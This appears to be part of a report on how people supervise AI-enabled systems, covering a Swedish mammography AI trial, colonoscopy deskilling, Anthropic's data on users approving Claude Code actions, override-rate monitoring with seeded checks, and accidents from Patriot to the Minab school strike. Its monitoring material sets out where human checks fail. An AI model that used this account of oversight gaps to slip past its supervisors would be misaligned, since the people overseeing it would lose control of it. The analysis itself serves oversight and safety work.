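Much better evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which had taken two more years to appear.

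| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial showed, with 44% fewer readings, that AI was unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It did not establish the 12% reduction reported by the news site ecancer, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

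AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening without AI (338 against 262), but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 against 93). Chance may explain part of the gap between 76 and 11. If chance does not explain it, most of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for about two years without AI, and finding them early could save lives or lead to treatment that the women never needed. Most were small invasive cancers, and the lowest-grade early cancers did not increase, which is somewhat encouraging. Later screening rounds should show more clearly whether finding the extra cancers early helps.

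MASAI used newer software than Lehman's radiologists had and gave radiologists a different job. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to finish reading before they turned on the AI's marks. Only mammograms with scores of 8 or more had marks, so most readings involved none of the false marks that older CAD produced in large numbers.

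Hernström and colleagues call the effect of showing the score a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should look harder at mammograms they know are high-risk and raise fewer false alarms on those they know are low-risk. But a radiologist who expects to find nothing may overlook a cancer, with no second reader to catch it. Interval cancers are the right measure of that danger, and it is reassuring that they did not rise.

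The trial cannot show how much better software, risk scores, delayed marks and the new division of labour each contributed, because screening in the AI group combined all four. Other trials suggest that the radiologist's role matters. In the CADET II trial, one reader with older CAD did about as well as two readers without it, according to AuntMinnie (2008). Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary in which newer AI raised detection by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. They think both the software and the way radiologists used it could explain the difference.

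The same 16 radiologists also read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. This kept differences in skill from distorting the comparison, but the radiologists knew when they had AI, and working with it could have changed how they read without it. Detection with AI was 20% higher than without it among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher among all women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. The gap could also have widened if they had become less careful without it. Comparing their later unaided readings with those from before the trial would help to distinguish between these explanations.

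MASAI gives an authority strong evidence about the whole system tested, including the software version, the instructions and the mostly experienced Swedish radiologists. The evidence is weaker for a clinic that buys the same software but shows the marks immediately or has less experienced doctors read alone.

### Losing skill while using AI

If people get worse at working without AI, technical monitoring may not reveal it, because the AI's accuracy stays the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients.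 The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the drop is quite uncertain. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

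A comment in the same journal called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of such deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, was more cautious, saying in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres between the two periods, such as in workload or patients' health, could have contributed. A stronger design would randomly assign centres to use AI or not and track unaided detection in both groups.

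Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, particularly for the experienced doctors described in Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. They may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less thoroughly because they were used to the AI pointing adenomas out. Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since practice at recognising adenomas would help doctors who had lost skill, while those who were searching less thoroughly might need a rule about how long to look.

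Other evidence counts against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". Lehman's 107 radiologists, who typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, caught more cancers without it than with it. However, nobody had measured their performance before they started using CAD, so they might have been even better then. The Polish result is therefore a reason for an organisation to measure its own operators' unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to predict how far that performance will fall.

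Skill loss can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. A year later, they find them in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that began after they started using AI would show a gain of eight percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only two points higher than the original rate.

### How people supervise AI agents

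A radiologist judges one image at a time, but an AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, and the person supervising it has to choose how often to check them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of its programming agent, Claude Code, made that choice between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything in advance.

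People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions in advance in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In Department of Defense terms, users were moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gained experience.

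Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean worse supervision, because an approval does little if nobody reads the request. For example, a new user asked to approve 100 steps one by one might click faster and faster and stop one harmful step in five. A more experienced user might let the agent run without approving any steps, but watch for problems, test the finished program and catch three harmful steps in five.

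Anthropic's data are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The data cover people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

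Most importantly, nobody knows how many turns users should have interrupted. Users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical details in 32% of interruptions, but they also interrupted because it was slow or doing too much (17%) or because they already had enough help (7%). Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This looks more like the agent improving than staff becoming careless, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

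Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about people approving actions without reading them is sound. The point applies best where people can test work and undo mistakes, as programmers usually can. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic examined across its wider customer base appeared to be irreversible. At the airbase, a mistaken jamming order may bring down a friendly drone before the operator notices the error half a minute later, so approval before the action is still worth having.

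### Monitoring operators in service

An organisation that runs an AI-enabled system can easily log every decision. The simplest figure to extract is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that operators reject, but it is easy to misread. In MASAI, radiologists were instructed to recall women in the AI's highest risk group unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues interpret this figure as showing how much the low false alarm rate depended on radiologists dismissing the AI's mistakes, but a manager who saw only the figure might suspect serious under-reliance.

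The ambiguity follows from how the rate is made up:

override rate = P(AI wrong) × P(override, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(override, given AI right).

Suppose, again using invented figures for the airbase, that 10% of the drone aid's flags are false. Crew A dismisses 80% of the false flags and 2% of the correct ones, so it overrides 8% + 1.8% = 9.8% of all flags. Crew B pays no attention and dismisses 9.8% of flags at random. The two crews have the same override rate, but 82% of Crew A's overrides are right, compared with 10% of Crew B's.

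Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the override rate falls from 9.8% to about 5%, an update may have improved the aid, cutting false flags from 10% to 4%, with Crew A as careful as before. Or the aid may be unchanged and Crew A may now dismiss only 32% of false flags, which would call for action. Setting a target for the override rate would make the problem worse, because operators could meet it without looking at the camera.

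To measure the accuracy of overrides, somebody has to establish afterwards what each object was. The base could review the recordings of every dismissed flag and a random sample of accepted ones. If it reviewed only the dismissals, it would miss the false flags that operators had accepted. In a sample of 100 accepted flags, Crew A would have about two false ones and Crew B about ten.

Soh and colleagues note that clinical audits of breast screening may take years, because only about seven women in 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist who reads 6,000 mammograms a year would therefore see about 42 cancers. If the radiologist caught 80% of them, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a good reader from a mediocre one.

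Screening programmes therefore also give radiologists test sets of difficult mammograms with known answers. *Radiologist Self-training* analysed 562 readings of such sets by 335 Australian radiologists and found no significant difference between those who took them at workshops and those who took them at work. This suggests that a workplace test can replace one at a workshop. But both groups knew they were being tested, so the comparison does not show how radiologists read when they think nobody is scoring them.

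Seeded checks, which hide cases with known answers in ordinary work, come closer to that. At the airbase, the software could occasionally add a false flag or an unflagged simulated drone to a normal shift. The base cannot disconnect the jammer while the jammer is on duty, so the software would have to block jamming for the simulated track alone, notify the operator immediately that it was a check, and remove the track if a real threat appeared. Checks should be rare enough that operators do not assume a strange track is a check.

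Response times are useful mainly in combination with these checks, as are most of the other figures in the log.

| Change in the log | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators dismiss fewer flags | The aid makes fewer mistakes | Operators have stopped checking | The share of seeded false flags they reject |
| Typical decision time falls from eight seconds to two | Operators have become skilled | They decide before looking at the camera | Accuracy on seeded flags that only the camera shows to be false |
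| Decision times rise at night | Drones are harder to identify in the dark | The shift has too few people | Decision times with an extra operator |
| Operators report fewer unflagged drones | The aid misses fewer | Operators rely on its silence | The share of seeded unflagged drones they find |

The organisation should decide before release which results will trigger action and who has the power to act. Suppose that crews rejected 80% of false flags in the operational test, and the base now seeds 20 false flags a month. It could investigate whenever crews reject 12 or fewer. If the true rejection rate were still 80% and the checks were independent, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 31 months. If the true rate had fallen to 60%, the base would have a 58% chance of noticing in the first month and an 83% chance within two.

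The response should depend on where the failures are. If only one operator is failing, retraining may be enough. If most crews accept the same false flag after an update, the base should return to the earlier version or stop using the aid in the conditions where it fails. If the aid still works but crews no longer find unflagged drones, the base could assign a second person to search. Mistakenly jamming a friendly aircraft would justify suspending use before the next monthly count.

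Withdrawing the aid is safe only if operators can still manage without it. Suppose that crews missed 20% of drones before they had the aid, and a fault has now raised the miss rate with the aid to 25%. Switching it off would help only if crews were still nearly as good without it as before. If they now find a fifth fewer drones unaided, a drop like the one in the Polish study, they would miss 36%, and switching the aid off would let more drones through. The base therefore needs to keep testing its crews without the aid and give them enough unaided practice in the simulator to take over when the aid fails.

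## What accident investigations show

Routine monitoring sometimes misses a problem until people have died. Investigators then examine logs, recordings and training files that the organisation may never have checked while the system seemed to work. They can compare what the operator did with what the designers had assumed. The airbase's assurance case divided the claim that the system would be used correctly into seven smaller claims, about the operator's role, selection, training, interface, workload, procedures and competence after updates. In each accident below, at least one of these claims appears to have been false.

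Two of the systems, the Patriot missile and the Boeing 737 MAX, used no machine learning. They followed rules that engineers had written, so their accidents are evidence about how people supervise automation but not about the mistakes that trained models make.

| Case | Machine learning | What the operator was expected to do | Main claim that proved false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, Iraq, 2003 | None | Recognise a wrong classification and stop the system from firing | Training produces measured competence |
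| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | None | Diagnose an unexpected nose-down movement within seconds | Time and workload allow a real decision |
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Yes | Watch the road and brake in an emergency | Operators follow procedures |
| Tesla Autopilot, crashes from 2018 to 2023 | Yes | Watch the road constantly | Operators follow procedures |
| School strike in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Yes | Verify the target before the strike | The operator has a defined role (if press reports are right) |

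### Patriot crews and automatic firing

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with Army air defence. He recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistaken identity is far more likely.

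During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. According to Energy Daily, a Royal Air Force board found that the Tornado's encrypted identification signal had failed and that the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board also found that the criteria for recognising an enemy missile were generic and did not consider that no Iraqi aircraft were flying to launch one.

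Commanders then added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

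The Army had certified these crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Hawley adds that training rewarded what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". A crew could therefore qualify without showing that it could recognise a wrong classification. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes the head of Army air defence complaining of "unwarranted trust in automation", but Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

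The Defense Science Board gave more weight to failures outside the crew. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had poor communication links with other units that could have told them what was flying nearby. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Experience since 2003 partly supports him. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

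### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high into the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the tail's stabiliser within about four seconds and counter it with switches on the control column, and that they could then cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing left MCAS out of their manual and training. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance but were wrong, and that leaving MCAS out of the manual and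 training had made it harder for crews to respond.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a fault in how Boeing had tested the assumption. Boeing had in effect run a seeded-failure test, but the simulator reproduced the stabiliser movement without the sensor failure that would cause it, which removed most of what made the failure hard to diagnose. In the accidents, the failed sensor also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so pilots had to find the real problem among several alarms.

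A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. One slow response does not establish an error rate, but it was a good reason to run more trials before assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds, especially as most airline pilots would know less about the aircraft than a test pilot did.

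Pilots could sometimes recover. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

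Investigators still disagree about that crew. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the aircraft properly under the procedures of the time. Even if the NTSB is right, Boeing's assumption is still weakly supported. Tate's condition requires that the intended pilots dependably use the aircraft correctly, and only one of the three crews recovered.

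### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs in detail how both the car and the operator failed.

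The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second, partly so that the operator could take over, and not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

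The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. In-car video shows her looking down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber could have shown good training records. Its course lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations. Trainees practised on a closed track with motorised pedestrian dummies and had to pass written and driving tests. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. The claim about training may therefore have been true even though the claim that operators followed procedures was false. Watching trainees on a closed track cannot show an instructor whether they will still be watching the road after months of uneventful driving.

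Uber could have checked whether its operators were using their phones, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it usually looked only after somebody reported a possible violation. In the autumn of 2017 it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A tablet had made recording unusual events simpler, but cutting the crew meant losing a second person who was keeping watch and would have noticed the phone.

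The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Tesla's Autopilot

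Uber employed its operators, whereas Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system for ordinary owners. It steers and controls the car's speed, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

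For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten or more in 19. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks, which relied largely on sensing hands on the steering wheel. This was poor evidence that a driver was watching the road. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting a driver's attempts to steer and switching its own steering off when the driver persisted, whereas rival systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed. Autopilot's design therefore gave drivers who wanted to stay involved a reason not to touch the wheel. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might also lead people to expect too much of the system.

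Another group of crashes involved confusion about what the car was doing. In 55 cases from the more detailed part of the review, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Of these crashes, 43 came within five seconds. The claim about the interface was also false for these drivers.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. Its filing said the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA describes five remedies, including a setting that also switches off the cruise control when a driver accidentally overrides the steering, which makes the change more obvious. This setting protects only the drivers who choose it.

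NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. At the same time, it opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem, listing 20 crashes of the kinds it had already identified. In October 2025 it began a separate investigation into reports that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, had broken traffic laws while drivers supervised it.

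Two reports from 2026 suggest that the problem may have continued after the recall, but neither establishes whether the recall worked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reports that Tesla's filing shows driver assistance was on when a 2024 Model Y left a Missouri motorway, but Tesla had details of the filing redacted. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a lawmaker's call in September for the regulator to act on misuse.

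Not every crash with Autopilot in use involves too much reliance on it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver whose car hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A better check on the driver's attention might not have prevented that crash.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing mostly children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

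US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that staff used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people could work at once, so this figure does not show how long anybody spent checking each target. It also does not show what Claude contributed to the choice of this particular target.

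By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. It began the inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

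Most public information about the inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the causes Bloomberg reported as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target.

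According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

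If this account is right, the claim about roles was false. Staff could approve a target believing that the software had checked the age of the intelligence, while the software's maker believed that this was the military's job. But the failure to pass on the analyst's discovery began in 2019, so the evidence does not support headlines that blame only AI. Nobody outside the inquiry knows what the staff had been taught about Maven, or how much time they had.

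David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but that would not show that the person used the system correctly, or could have done so. A person who approves a target from an old record decides without the most important information if the screen does not show that the record is old.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident even when that person had little control over what happened. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of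 Air France flight 447 in 2009.

The aftermath in Tempe fits her description well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule, so some of the blame was fair. But she had not chosen to disable the Volvo's brakes, remove her colleague or leave the videos unwatched. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the US Navy also initially blamed the crew after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, and that later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

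Elish's objection applies to assurance cases, because a case that names the operator as a safeguard may provide an excuse in advance for blaming them. Suppose the airbase's case states that operators compare every flag with the camera picture, and one night an operator jams a friendly drone without checking the picture. The contractor can then cite the case to argue that the aid worked as described and that the operator failed to make the required check.

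"Operators will check every flag" is a claim by the designer and the employer, who have to prove it before anybody uses the system. If an operator fails in a foreseeable way, that is evidence that the claim was false. If a regulator had required Uber to show that a lone operator would stay attentive for a whole shift, the company would have had to look at its own videos. A similar requirement would have made Boeing test whether pilots responded within four seconds when all the alarms were sounding. An assurance case also requires someone to sign the claim, and it leaves a dated record of who accepted it and on what evidence.

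I think the reply succeeds only where somebody independent checks the evidence and can refuse permission.

 

If the authority accepts attendance lists, or a signed statement that the operator has read the rules, the claim looks proven and the operator is more exposed than before. The reply also fails if the operator lacks the time, information or power to do what the claim requires, because evidence of diligence cannot then make the safeguard work. The reply is also weaker for consumer products. A Tesla driver, for example, has no employer, and the manufacturer both writes the instructions and designs the check on whether drivers follow them.

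Courts may not follow the logic of an assurance case either. US law bars NTSB reports from civil actions for damages arising from the accident, so a finding that the employer supervised badly does not automatically count in a claim against it. An operator can also deserve most of the blame. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) appears to describe the same crash in which the driver floored the accelerator. If a court finds that the driver did so recklessly, the case will have little to do with a safeguard that relied too heavily on a person.

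### How far an accident can be generalised

A single accident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also reveal a sequence of events that no test team had imagined, such as an order to ready a launcher causing it to fire. An assurance team can treat each sequence as a defeater and test how its own operators respond to it.

Accidents are poor evidence of how often people fail. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board notes that, with 60 Patriot units deployed, the batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The same two accidents therefore give very different rates, and an authority would need to decide whether to count per engagement, per sortie or per observation before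 it could call the rate high or low.

The number of crashes involving Autopilot is uncertain because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA therefore based its finding of a defect partly on how the crashes happened, and did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates across manufacturers.

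Crash files also overrepresent inattentive drivers, because attentive ones usually avoid the crash. Suppose that inattentive drivers crash in one of every 100 encounters with a hazard, and attentive drivers in one of every 10,000. If drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, inattentive drivers account for 84% of the crashes. If drivers are inattentive half the time, the share is 99%. An investigator who finds that nearly every driver who crashed was looking away therefore learns how the crashes happen, but very little about how often drivers in general look away.

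Hindsight can also bias investigators, because they know which warning mattered. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because, it said, there was enough evidence to stop the Patriot missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. The board knew that the ballistic missile did not exist, but the director had a missile track on the screen and very little time.

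In the Tempe crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the NTSB allowed an attentive driver less time than that to see her and respond. The car was still leaving a bend when the sensors detected her, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane.

Investigators can also guard against hindsight bias by looking for warning signs recorded before the accident. Hawley had warned about crews and automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, Boeing had recorded a slow pilot response in a simulator in 2012, and Uber had disciplined 18 operators for using their phones. Investigators should also ask how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

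Organisations can also learn the wrong lesson from an accident. Patriot commanders put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, and that arrangement led to the loss of the F/A-18 about ten days later. The commanders were at war and had little time to test the change. An organisation with more time should treat each remedy as a new claim about how its operators will behave, and test it with a crew that does not know what will happen.

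## What laws and standards accept as proof of competent use

The US Army had certified the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft, and the operator in Uber's test car had completed the company's training. Laws and standards rely heavily on certificates and training records, along with written instructions and audit reports. How much a document proves depends on what people had to do to get it. A rule may require only that training took place, or it may require operators to show that they are competent or that they and the machine perform well together. An auditor can quickly confirm attendance from an office, but an examiner has to assess competence, and team performance has to be tested in a trial.

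### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment without controlling the weapon manually. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill, cite a congressional analyst's example in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

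The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of system failure. This is close to Tate's condition on correct use, because a developer cannot excuse an unintended attack by showing that the machine worked as designed.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. This rule alone requires only that training took place. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, give clear feedback on the system's status, and be "readily understandable to trained operators". Because the last requirement covers only trained operators, designers can blame the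 training rather than the interface when an operator misreads the screen.

Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version, unlike the 2012 original, requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. Deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain, had spread between the two versions.

The directive requires stricter proof for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They first review the design and the plans for testing. Before fielding, they must verify that the system, its interface, its procedures and its training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test of the whole team. But a crew that can exercise judgement in a demonstration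 may not do so reliably, and the directive does not set an error rate or a number of crews, or require the demonstration to include cases where the AI is wrong.

Many systems are exempt from review by these officials. The operator of the airbase's drone-detection aid decides whether to jam, which makes the whole system semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. Even if the aid could start the jammer itself, it would probably be exempt, because the directive also exempts supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as drones. A Patriot battery firing automatically at missiles would probably be exempt too. The exemption for supervised systems makes sense when an attack leaves seconds to respond, but it also covers work that is very hard to supervise. Exempt weapons still require testing and certification of training.

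A software update can lead to new tests of the weapon. After the first operational test, developers must show that changes have not weakened critical safety features. If the algorithms, missions or targets have changed so much that an earlier senior approval no longer covers them, senior officials must review the weapon again. These rules do not expressly require anyone to retest the operators, so version 4 of the drone aid could pass every check on its safety features while crews kept dismissing flags over the river out of habit.

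The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but not the rules on testing and training. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon does not have to explain in the notice how commanders will know that operators are ready.

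### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed the latest revision as January 2023, and Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gave the same date in the July/August issue of Arms Control Today. An assurance case that cites the directive should therefore give the date of the version used.

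The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four as properties of the system. It covers people through a training curriculum, due within 120 days, which must ensure that relevant personnel learn to use AI according to guidance and keep up with its capabilities and limits. It does not mention a test at the end of the training.

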